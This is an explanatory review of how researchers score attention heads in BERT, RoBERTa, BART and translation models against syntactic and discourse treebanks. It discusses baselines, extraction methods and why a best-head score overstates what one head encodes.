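# Best attention heads and distributed linguistic knowledge in language models

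## How attention heads are scored for linguistic structure

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict words in text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which contain many parallel units called attention heads that assign weights to pairs of words. Grammatical analyses also link pairs of words, such as a verb and its object or a noun and its article. Since about 2018, researchers have derived a grammatical analysis from each head's weights, compared it with one made by human annotators, and reported the head that matches best. Some have done the same with discourse structure, the links between the clauses and sentences of a whole document.

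A match is interesting because the model isn't taught any grammar. BERT, the 2018 Google model that most of the early studies examined, learned from 3.3 billion tokens of raw English text by filling in hidden words and judging whether one passage followed another. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found single heads in it that link verbs to their direct objects with high accuracy. The score alone does not show that the model knows what a direct object is, or that the knowledge is located in that head.

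### Attention weights

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with several attention heads that run in parallel. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 in total.

From the current vector of each token *i* a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, multiplying the vector by three matrices whose entries come from training. Then

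$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* the length of the query vector. The formula on the left, a softmax, turns the query-key products for token *i* into positive shares that sum to 1. The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and researchers say that *i* "attends to" *j* by that much. The formula on the right mixes the value vectors in those proportions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the step: the layer sums the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the token's vector, which later layers take as input.

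For one sentence, each head produces a square table of weights with one row per attending token, so BERT-base produces 144 tables. A head's score uses only its table. It ignores the value vectors, which determine what the head passes on. Ferrando and colleagues warn that weights alone overlook the size of these vectors, since a token with a small value vector can receive most of the attention and contribute very little.

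In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. GPT-style models, which produce text from left to right, block attention to later tokens, so in "Dogs chase the cat" the word "dogs" cannot attend to its verb. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) therefore uses the larger of the attention weights in the two directions for each pair of words.

### From weights to a parse

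Most studies compare attention heads with dependency trees. In a dependency tree, as *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it, a single root word has no parent, every other word has exactly one, and a single path leads from the root to each word. Each link has a label such as subject, object or determiner. Linguists also call the parent the "head", which is different from an attention head. A treebank is a collection of sentences whose trees annotators drew or corrected by hand. The Universal Dependencies project has almost 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages, which share a set of 37 relations.

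Annotators label words, but BERT attends between tokens, so the attention weights between tokens must first be converted into weights between words. Clark and colleagues add up the weights going to a split word's tokens and average the weights coming from them, so the attention from each word still sums to 1. About 8% of the words in their data are split into several tokens. If a verb's attention weights to the two tokens of its object are 0.3 and 0.2, its weight to the whole object is 0.5.

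The simplest way to turn the converted table into a parser is the argmax method: for each word, take the other word with the largest weight and treat it as the parent. Clark and colleagues do this, and they also try the opposite direction, from parent to dependent. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, score one head on one relation by the share of links it gets right. With $\alpha_{im}$ now standing for the weight between whole words, that is

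$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\mathbf{1}\big[\alpha_{ij}=\max_{m}\alpha_{im}\big]$$

Here *R* is the set of treebank links for the relation, each written as a pair with the attending word *i* first and its correct partner *j* second. The bracket equals 1 if word *i* gives its largest weight to *j*, and 0 otherwise. Each direction gets its own score. For objects, the score is the share of verb-object links in which the object's largest weight falls on the right verb. A weight of 0.9 and a weight of 0.3 earn the same credit if each is the largest in its row. BERT also places a separator token between passages, and over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes there, so a parse often depends on the remaining attention. Clark and colleagues ignore the separators when they pick parents, and report that this makes little difference to accuracy for most heads.

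Nothing forces argmax links to form a tree, since two words can each have the other as parent. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, therefore use argmax to look for specialist heads, which follow a single relation, and a tree-building algorithm to look for a generalist, a head whose weights amount to a whole parse. Three such algorithms recur:

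- Chu-Liu-Edmonds finds the maximum spanning tree, the valid tree whose links have the highest total weight.
- Eisner's algorithm makes the same search among projective trees only, those one can draw without crossing links.
- CKY builds a constituency tree, in which phrases nest inside larger phrases, by working up from single units and keeping the best split of every span.

Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021), in *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, ran all three on the heads of a summarisation model, using clause-like discourse units instead of words. Whole documents are too long for BERT's input, so Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, moved a window along the text one token at a time and averaged the overlapping tables.

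Head scoring is appealing because it requires no training. The main alternative is a probe, a small model trained to predict linguistic labels from the network's internal values, but a probe can learn some of the grammar on its own. Head scoring uses annotated data only to choose which head to report.

### Scores and baselines

The usual measure for a whole dependency tree is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words assigned the correct parent, ignoring link labels. In the undirected version, UUAS, a link is correct if it joins the right two words, even if parent and dependent are reversed. The counterpart for constituency trees is a span score, the proportion of phrases or discourse spans that match the annotated tree.

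UAS can score either an individual head or a whole model. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, extracted a tree from every head of their translation models and gave each head its own UAS. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the best head for each relation and computed a single UAS for the model. This score, which they explicitly describe as model-level, combines different heads, so a UAS of 50 does not mean that any one head gets half the parents right. They define a separate score for individual heads.

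A parser can recover some English syntax from word order alone. On 1,000 English sentences, with the true root of each supplied, Raganato and Tiedemann measured 35.08 UAS for a right-branching tree, which just links neighbouring words in one direction. A left-branching tree scored 10.39, a tree from random weights 10.1, and a supervised parser 88.22. Clark and colleagues' right-branching baseline scores only 26.3 on newspaper text with a different annotation scheme, so a baseline from one treebank can't be used to judge a head on another.

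For a single relation, the natural comparison is a positional baseline, which finds the most common distance between the word and its parent and always guesses that distance. In Htut and colleagues' data, this rule is correct for 40.5% of objects and 78.7% of adjectival modifiers. Many papers also report a randomly initialised model, a network of the same design with untrained weights, which is much easier to beat. The best heads of an untrained BERT-large got 12.9% and 11.1% on the same two relations. The gap is similar in discourse, where Huber and Carenini's untrained BERT reached 13.3 UAS on RST-DT, a treebank of newspaper articles, against 40.4 for a simple chain of discourse units. A head could therefore triple the untrained score and still do worse than a rule that ignores what the words are. One advantage of the untrained baseline is that its score also comes from a search for the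 best head, while the positional rule involves no such search.

### A constructed example

In the sentence "Dogs chase the cat", the root is "chase". It is the parent of "dogs" (its subject) and "cat" (its object), and "cat" is the parent of "the" (its determiner). The weights below are made up for illustration. Each row shows how one word divides its attention.

Head A:

| | dogs | chase | the | cat |
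|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **chase** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **the** | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **cat** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Head B:

| | dogs | chase | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **chase** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **the** | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **cat** | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

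Three words have a parent to find. Using argmax, head A correctly attaches "dogs" to "chase" and "the" to "cat", but wrongly attaches "cat" to "the", so it scores 2 out of 3, or 67%. Head B gets only "cat" right, so it scores 33%. The best-head score is therefore head A's 67%.

But a rule that always picks the next word also scores 67%, by getting the same two links right. Head B finds the object, which the rule misses, and a report of only the best head would leave that out.

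The extraction method also affects a head's score. Suppose one runs Chu-Liu-Edmonds on head A and supplies the true root. "The" and "cat" each link most strongly to the other, but a tree can't contain both links. The best valid tree keeps "the" under "cat" (0.70), moves "cat" to "chase" (0.25) and leaves "dogs" under "chase" (0.70), for a total of 1.65. Head A now scores 3 out of 3 with the same weights. The object link came from the tree constraint and the supplied root, since its weight was only half that of the link it replaced. Head B's links already form a tree, so its score stays at 33%.

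### How heads can divide a structure between them

Under argmax, heads A and B are complementary because they carry different parts of the structure and together cover all three links. Information is localised when one head or very few carry it and the others add little. For example, one head might find every object, so that averaging in the other 143 changes nothing. Heads are redundant when they carry the same information. If two heads both link every article to its noun, either could replace the other.

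Jointly encoded information can be recovered from several heads together but from none of them alone. For example, two heads might each attend to the first word of some sentences and the last word of others, with no pattern in either head, but attend to the same position exactly when the subject is plural. Comparing the two heads would then show whether the subject is singular or plural, even though neither head gives any clue by itself.

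Two heads that each identify 50% of objects correctly may be correct on the same half or on opposite halves, and their scores alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Information theory offers exact versions of the distinctions. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, take two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$, which could be two heads, and a target $Y$, which could be the correct parent. They split what the sources jointly reveal about the target into four terms:

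$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about $Y$ from knowing the sources. Red is the information about $Y$ that either source can supply on its own, each Un term is the information that only one source supplies, and Syn (synergy) is the information that only the two sources together supply. When information is localised, one Un term accounts for nearly all of *I*. Both Un terms are large when heads are complementary, Red is large when they are redundant, and Syn measures joint encoding.

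Computing *I* for each source and for the pair gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of the terms. A common choice sets Red to the smaller of the two single-source values, which forces at least one Un term to zero. If two heads each supply one bit about the parse, and the two bits are unrelated, this formula gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information, even though the heads have nothing in common. Riedl and Rosas themselves say that the choice suits Gaussian variables and may not suit others. They add that the full decomposition becomes intractable at six sources, so with 144 heads researchers have to use pairs, small subsets or summary measures.

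### From a best head to the model's knowledge

To get from "this head scores highest" to "the model knows this relation, keeps the knowledge here and uses it", one needs four premises:

1. The head beats a fair baseline, one that exploits word order and comes from the same treebank.
2. The surplus over that baseline is not a product of the search through many heads.
3. The information sits in that head, rather than in several heads of which it happens to score highest.
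4. The model uses what the head carries when it makes predictions.

A fair baseline and an honest search over heads are enough to support the claim that a head matches a linguistic relation, because that claim is only about a correlation between attention weights and annotation. The claim that the knowledge is in that head also depends on all the other heads, which the best head's score doesn't measure. The claim that the model relies on the head is causal, and comparing weights with a treebank cannot establish it, however good the match.

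The search for the best head is a problem because researchers usually choose an oracle head, meaning one selected with the same annotated data on which they report its score. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (2023) treats the score of such a head as an upper bound, since researchers can't identify it without checking every head.

Clark and colleagues wanted to find out what information BERT had learned, and they count a head that tracks a relation as a finding even if the model does not always use that head in a given task. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) warn that looking at a finished model can turn up side effects of training that do not contribute to its abilities. They found no correlation between syntactic attention and capability across BERT models that differed only in their random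 seed, but their experiments on the training process found that syntactic attention did play a causal role.

Most studies do not include such experiments. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models and classed 81% of the work as purely observational. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The success rate hardly varied across grammatical phenomena, although the accuracy of the models' output does. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that finding a feature inside a model does not reliably show that the model uses it.

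A model may encode a linguistic structure even if its best head scores poorly. The information may be spread over heads that each score badly, or it may be in the value vectors, which the score leaves out. Htut and colleagues found no generalist head in BERT that clearly beat a trivial baseline, and they concluded that attention weights may reveal little of the syntactic knowledge that other tests find in BERT.

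## What the best head shows about one relation and about a whole parse

The first of the four premises is that a head beats a baseline built on word order. The best head does so by more than 40 points on some single relations, but on whole parses its margin is usually small and sometimes negative. The studies behind these findings mostly appeared between 2018 and 2021 and examined translation models, BERT and close relatives of BERT, all old and small by current standards. Researchers still cite these studies as the evidence that syntactic heads exist.

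### Single relations

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, whose dependency trees follow the Stanford Dependencies scheme. They scored all 144 heads on every relation with the argmax method, in both directions, and reported the best. Their positional baseline uses the best fixed offset for each relation. The table below gives their results for the most common relations and, in the last five rows, for others on which some head does well. Head 8-10 is the tenth head in layer 8.

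| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |
| Preposition | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Noun compound | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Adjectival modifier | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
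| Adverbial modifier | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 |
| Auxiliary | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Passive auxiliary | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Clausal complement | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| Clause marker | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 |
| Verb particle | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |

Direct objects are the clearest success. Head 8-10 picks the correct verb 86.8% of the time, while always choosing the word two places before the object, which is the verb in "chase the cat", is right 40.0% of the time. The clearest failure is on noun compounds such as "stock market", where head 4-10 is right 70.4% of the time. Always choosing the next word is only 0.2 points less accurate, so the head's score is no evidence that it represents compounds.

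Head 4-10 is also the best head for adjectival modifiers, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. It does more than attend to the next word, since it gets 82.5% of passive auxiliaries right, while the next-word rule gets 40.5%.

Even a wide margin over a fixed offset shows only that distance isn't the whole explanation, not that the head represents the grammatical relation itself. A head that attended from each determiner to the nearest noun on its right would probably also beat the fixed-offset baseline of 51.7%, and it would only need to tell nouns from other words.

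Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, the link between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the president" and "she". They checked whether a head, attending from the main word of each mention, gave the most weight to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. Head 5-4 got 65% right. Choosing the nearest other mention scored 27%, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and a simple system of ordered rules 69%. The head is 13 points better than word matching, but it is behind the rules on pronouns (64 against 70), names (73 against 77) and other noun phrases (58 against 60). Clark and colleagues suggest that the gap may be smallest for other noun phrases because the head can match synonyms.

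Htut and colleagues repeated the exercise on BERT-large and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained longer on more text. They used an English treebank from Universal Dependencies and counted a link as correct regardless of its direction. They took their positional baseline from Voita, Talbot and colleagues' *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which applied it to translation models, using an automatic parser's output instead of human annotation.

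| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa | Positional baseline | Untrained BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Nominal modifier | 66.7 | 47.4 | 35.4 | 13.8 |
| Adjectival modifier | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverbial modifier | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

BERT-large's scores for objects, determiners and subjects are within about two points of BERT-base's, even though the two models were tested on different treebanks. For the two kinds of modifier in the last rows, RoBERTa's best head scores less than one point above the positional baseline.

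Htut and colleagues also tested copies of BERT-large that had been trained further. A copy trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical scored about the same as before. A copy trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another improved on some clause-level relations, and its best head's score for clausal subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But all the reported percentages for that relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the treebank has only 27 examples of it and that the rise amounts to four of them.

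Comparing languages helps to separate grammar from word order. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested multilingual BERT, a single model for 104 languages, on 18 of them. The best positional rule finds 39% of subjects in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the object and its modifiers often stand between the subject and the verb. The ninth head in layer 3 finds 60% in English and 52% in Hindi, where a head that only tracked distance would have done far worse.

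### Whole parses

Raganato and Tiedemann trained models to translate from English into seven languages. They extracted a tree from each of the 48 heads in each model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. The best head overall, in the English-Chinese model, reached 38.87 UAS, against 35.08 for the right-branching baseline. In the Czech, German, Finnish and Russian models, the best head beat the baseline by one point or less. In the Estonian and Turkish models, the best head scored below the baseline, at 35.07 and 31.81.

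One head in the Czech model scores exactly 35.08. This may not be a coincidence, because in the sample trees Raganato and Tiedemann looked at, the higher-scoring ones link each word to the next, as the baseline does. Some lower-scoring heads seemed to follow longer links. So choosing the head with the highest UAS can favour one that reproduces the baseline over one that captures something the baseline misses. Raganato and Tiedemann concluded that every layer has at least one head with a significant amount of dependency structure. That is true compared with random trees, but most of the advantage disappears compared with right-branching ones.

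BERT did little better. Clark and colleagues' best head across all relations scored 34.5 UAS, which they considered "not much better" than the right-branching baseline's 26.3. When Limisiewicz and colleagues applied Raganato and Tiedemann's method to English BERT, the best head reached 37.2 UAS, slightly below the best translation head. Htut and colleagues' trees mostly beat right-branching, but not by much, even though their tree-building algorithm was given the true root of each sentence and the baseline was not.

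In the same experiments, the extraction method also changed which model scored best. On subjects, objects and the two kinds of modifier, RoBERTa scored lowest of the five trained models when Htut and colleagues used argmax, and highest when they took the links from spanning trees.

Ravishankar and colleagues report the most favourable results. In all 18 languages, their best single heads beat a baseline that links neighbouring words. The best head got 47% of links right in English, still less than half, against 36% for the baseline. In Czech the scores were 53% and 40%, and in French, Italian and Chinese the margin was one point. They ignored the direction of links and multiplied the attention weights in the two directions before building the tree, and either choice could raise a head's score.

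Results for constituency trees are similar. Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, compared the attention rows of neighbouring words, split the sentence where the rows differed most, and then split each part in the same way. The trees were scored by F1, which combines the share of true phrases found with the share of proposed phrases that are true. The best head scored 39.47 in BERT-base and 39.60 in RoBERTa-base, while a right-branching baseline scored 39.46. Luo's method includes a bias towards right-branching trees because English sentences tend to have that shape. A head whose rows differed equally everywhere would therefore produce the right-branching tree, so matching the baseline is not evidence that a head has learned grammar.

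The results varied by phrase type, though. BERT's best heads found 46% of noun phrases, compared with 25% for the right-branching baseline, and 65% of adverb phrases, compared with 38%. They did slightly worse than the baseline on verb phrases and subordinate clauses. In English, these often run to the end of the sentence, and a right-branching tree captures such phrases automatically.

### Specialists, generalists and tables of best heads

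Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has specialist heads but no generalist, and by 2021 Ravishankar and colleagues could call this the consensus. The two halves of the conclusion are about different quantities. Let $s_{h,r}$ be the share of links of relation *r* that head *h* gets right, and $w_r$ the share of all links that belong to *r*. The best candidate for a generalist scores

$$G=\max_h \sum_r w_r\, s_{h,r}$$

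A table that lists the best head for each relation corresponds to a different sum:

$$C=\sum_r w_r \max_h s_{h,r}$$

*C* is never lower than *G*, and they are equal only if one head is best or tied for best at every relation. In the earlier example, "Dogs chase the cat", *G* is 67%, the score of head A, while *C* is 100%, because head B supplies the one link that head A misses.

Clark and colleagues' table has nine different best heads for its 14 relations, so its accuracy column does not show that any one BERT head parses English at 70% or 80%. The plain average of the 14 accuracies is 73%, more than twice the score of the best single head. (This average is not an estimate of *C*, since it ignores how common each relation is.) The baseline column has a similar gap, even though a fixed offset uses no knowledge of grammar. It averages 49%, while the best single offset gets 26.3% of all links.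 Much of the gap therefore comes from choosing a new head or offset for each relation.

Each row also scores a head only on words already known to stand in the relation. Someone using the table as a parser would have to know that "cat" is an object before choosing head 8-10. In the experiment, the treebank supplied that label. The head's score also does not depend on where the other words attend.

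The low overall scores come partly from words outside the relation a head specializes in. Clark and colleagues report that in head 8-10, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator token. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, changing that attention has very little effect on BERT's output. They suggest that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. But the scoring rule ignores the separator and takes the largest remaining weight, however small, so it records a prediction even where the head may have been doing nothing. Even a head that identifies one relation well should therefore score poorly on whole parses.

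Later work sometimes blurs these distinctions. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) writes that heads for specific syntactic relations "have also been amply shown" and gives the example of a BERT head that links "its" to "plant" across five intervening tokens. The claim is well supported for BERT, but one of the five studies cited for it, by Raganato and Tiedemann, scores only whole trees and so cannot show which relation a head tracks. The model-level UAS that Aoyama and Wilcox computed for more recent models is a case of *C*, not *G*.

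### Annotation conventions

A head's score also depends on how linguists chose to draw the trees. In "the company's profits", the Penn Treebank makes "company" the dependent of "profits", but head 7-6 links the "'s" to "profits". Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, and their 80.5% for possessives includes it. They think such disagreements show that BERT's syntactic behaviour is a by-product of its training and not a copy of a human scheme. That seems right, and a strict score would understate what the head does with possessives. Still, accepting a second answer after seeing what the head does makes the test easier, and the comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same allowance. Limisiewicz and colleagues went further and modified the Universal Dependencies annotation to fit BERT's attention, though they also report parsing results without the changes.

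Prepositions show how much a head's score can depend on the annotation scheme. In "sat on the mat", Stanford Dependencies attaches "on" to "sat" and "mat" to "on", while Universal Dependencies attaches "mat" to "sat" and "on" to "mat". Clark and colleagues' best heads score 66.7% on the first Stanford link and 76.3% on the second. Htut and colleagues' best BERT-large heads score 32.1% on the first Universal Dependencies link and 88.8% on the second. The models and texts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a link from a verb to a noun several words away is harder to find than one from a verb to the preposition beside it.

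For every relation in Clark and colleagues' table except objects of prepositions, the best head attends from the dependent to its parent. They attribute this to argmax returning a single word, since a word has only one parent but may have several dependents. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), a study that trained probes on large language models, cites the pattern as a hint that models may find the parent given the dependent. Its probes were also much more accurate on some relations than on others, so uneven scores are not peculiar to BERT or to single heads. The probes did worse on relations where the parents were a more varied set of words.

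### Syntactic knowledge beyond the best head

Htut and colleagues suggest that attention weights may reveal little of what BERT knows about syntax, which assumes that BERT knows a good deal more. The broadest evidence on this is a review by Graichen and colleagues of work up to July 2025. It includes results on BLiMP, a test that uses pairs of English sentences differing in one detail, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Models average 72%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model equals or beats human performance in 7 of 11 categories. Models do best on agreement and worse on phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. Graichen and colleagues conclude that the models encode a non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge, even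 allowing for journals' preference for positive results.

Studies of attention heads contribute little to that conclusion. The review classes them as mechanistic work, which examines a model's components. Of 140 such papers, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, but this figure relies on each paper's own account of its results. The methods varied too much for Graichen and colleagues to combine the findings in more detail. They cite an earlier narrative review for the existence of specialised heads, and they exclude translation models. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in their database, and 69% of the papers test only English.

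In the review, models that do well on one BLiMP category also tend to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. Graichen and colleagues read this as a sign of a general syntactic ability. Such an ability is compatible with different heads specialising in different relations, and a model's best-head score for one relation need not follow its overall ability. RoBERTa-large has the top BLiMP results among the models with complete scores by category, but in Htut and colleagues' experiments its best heads score lower than those of the cased version of BERT-large (the version that distinguishes capital letters) on all 15 relations. This is only one pair of models, and they split words into tokens differently, but the result is a reason to be cautious about ranking models by their best heads.

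In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measured how much syntax an attention head could extract if it had the right weights. They built a probe with the same form as one head and trained it to predict dependency trees from the vectors that BERT passes to its own heads. By their estimate, the tree of an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information, and the probe recovered up to 28.0 bits, or 90%. The same probe recovered far less from an untrained model. BERT's actual heads, scored on the same task, produced nothing that closely resembled a syntax tree. Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether BERT uses the information available to its heads, and suggest that each head may use only part of it.

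Ravishankar and colleagues showed that a real head can come much closer to a full parse if training rewards it. After they trained multilingual BERT further on parsing, its best head's score rose from 47 to 71 in English and from 53 to 78 in Czech, but only from 41 to 45 in French. These scores come from the training sentences, so they show how much of a parse a head can represent, not how well it would parse new text. The design of an attention head therefore doesn't prevent it from capturing many relations, but learning to fill in missing words doesn't seem to produce a head that does.

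Htut and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too broad if it refers to attention weights in general. A probe that Clark and colleagues trained on the weights of all 144 heads reached 61 UAS, or 77 with word vectors added, compared with 34.5 for the best single head.

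## What the minimum, median, mean and maximum over heads show

Xiao and colleagues extracted discourse trees from summarisation models and concluded that a single head typically holds most of the discourse information. Their evidence is that the best head scores far above an average, but there are several ways to average over heads, and they give very different numbers.

### One head in a summarisation model

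Most of this work uses Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which divides a text into elementary discourse units, roughly clauses, and joins them into a tree covering the whole document. "Although it was raining, Ana walked to the shop to buy milk" has three units. "Ana walked to the shop" is the nucleus, the most central part. The other two are satellites. "To buy milk" gives the purpose of the walk, and "Although it was raining" concedes a difficulty. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) illustrates RST with a similar tree from GUM, a treebank of many genres. A constituency tree for Ana's sentence joins the walk and its purpose into a span, then joins that span to the concession. A dependency tree makes the walk the parent of both other units. Real trees are much larger, since documents average 57 units in RST-DT and 107 in the version of GUM that Xiao and colleagues used.

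Xiao and colleagues trained six summarisers on two news collections to select the most important units of an article. BERT turns each unit into a vector, and a small transformer then processes the sequence, so every head in that transformer produces a table of weights between units. The smallest transformer had two layers of one head each, and the largest had six layers of eight heads each. In most of their experiments, the researchers averaged the tables of all the heads in a layer and built one tree from the result.

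They then scored the 48 heads of one of the largest models individually, using Chu-Liu-Edmonds to build the trees. The second head in the second layer was best on all three treebanks. On GUM it reached 34.53 UAS, compared with 19.51 for "the average attention matrix".

The 19.51 does not seem to come from the same model. The closest GUM score in the appendix is 19.50, for the first layer of the smallest model trained on the same news collection. That layer has only one head, so its score involves no averaging. For the 48-head model, the averaged tables score 4.01 in the first layer and 13.14 in the second. The best head is in the second layer, so its score should be compared with 13.14, which makes the gap 21 points instead of 15.

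The correction strengthens the finding that the best head does much better than its layer's averaged table. But the averaged table's score does not show how well the other seven heads do individually, so it can't establish Xiao and colleagues' claim that one head captures "the vast majority of discourse information".

The baseline also matters. Xiao and colleagues compare their trees with trees built from random weights, which score 0.92 on GUM. That is about the same as guessing, since a random guess at a unit's parent in a document of 107 units is right about 0.9% of the time. The chain baseline, which links each unit to the one before it, is much harder to beat. Huber and Carenini later measured it at 41.7 on a newer version of GUM, seven points above Xiao and colleagues' best head.

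The newer figure probably holds for the older version too. Huber and Carenini's chain and reversed chain together cover every link between neighbours, and their scores add up to 53.9. In the older version, Xiao and colleagues found that 53.3% of the annotated links join neighbours.

The head scores below the chain baseline but still captures structure that the chain lacks. Only 40% of the links in its GUM trees join neighbours. Of the links it gets right, 22% join units further apart, and these make up about one in six of all the distant links in the annotation. The chain finds no distant links.

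### The four statistics for dependency trees

Huber and Carenini scored all 144 heads of BERT-base and the 192 heads in the encoder of BART-large, a model with one part that reads text and another that writes it. Their main results table gives only the best head. An appendix adds the minimum, median and mean. These are the UAS figures for dependency trees, built with Eisner's algorithm:

| Model and treebank | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum | Chain baseline |
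|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RST-DT | 6.6 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| Untrained BERT, RST-DT | 7.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 40.4 |
| BERT, GUM | 6.7 | 16.0 | 21.2 | 45.2 | 41.7 |
| Untrained BERT, GUM | 7.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 41.7 |
| BART, RST-DT | 4.1 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| Untrained BART, RST-DT | 8.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 40.4 |
| BART, GUM | 2.6 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 41.8 | 41.7 |
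| Untrained BART, GUM | 8.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 41.7 |

Eisner's algorithm always returns a valid tree, so even untrained heads get some links right by chance. Their scores fall within a narrow range, and the mean equals the median, so no group of heads stands out.

On RST-DT, the median for trained BERT is 17.4, while the best untrained head scores 13.3, so at least half of BERT's heads (72) score higher than every untrained head. The same is true in the other three comparisons. Training raised scores across much of the model, which the maximum alone could not show.

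A widespread shift may not be towards discourse structure, because heads that simply attended more to nearby text would also produce more chain-like trees and score higher. The median head still scores 23 points below the chain, so a typical head is a poor discourse parser.

The mean of BERT's dependency scores is 4.2 points above the median, which indicates a group of high-scoring heads. The best head could not produce this gap by itself. If the other 143 heads all scored the median of 17.4, a single head at 45.3 would raise the mean only to 17.6. For the mean to reach 21.6 with this median and maximum, at least 13 heads must score above 21.6.

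Only the maximum exceeds the chain baseline. BERT's margin is 4.9 points on RST-DT and 3.5 on GUM, and BART's is 1.3 and 0.1. For dependency trees, the margin is wide only over the untrained model and the reversed chain, although the paper's introduction says that the captured structures beat simple baselines "by a wide margin".

With margins this small, the best heads may mostly be tracking adjacency. Huber and Carenini compared the trees from the best heads with several others on GUM and found that the dependency trees aligned mainly with the chain, which they call a potential weakness. The overlap was highest for a BART model fine-tuned to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, which also had the highest UAS of the four BART models they tested.

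They also report that over 16% of the dependency links that the heads get right are missing from the supervised parsers' trees, so the heads might help improve a parser. This is weaker evidence that the heads capture more than adjacency, since a chain would presumably also get some links right that a supervised parser misses.

A head can score only slightly higher than the chain baseline, which links every unit to the previous one, and still recover quite different links. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, which uses chats from an online game, reports 56.8 for the baseline and 57.6 for BART's best head. The trees from BART's attention recover about 20% of the links between non-adjacent units, while the baseline recovers none. They also miss some adjacent links, all of which the baseline finds. A study has to report the two kinds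 of link separately to show what a head adds to the baseline.

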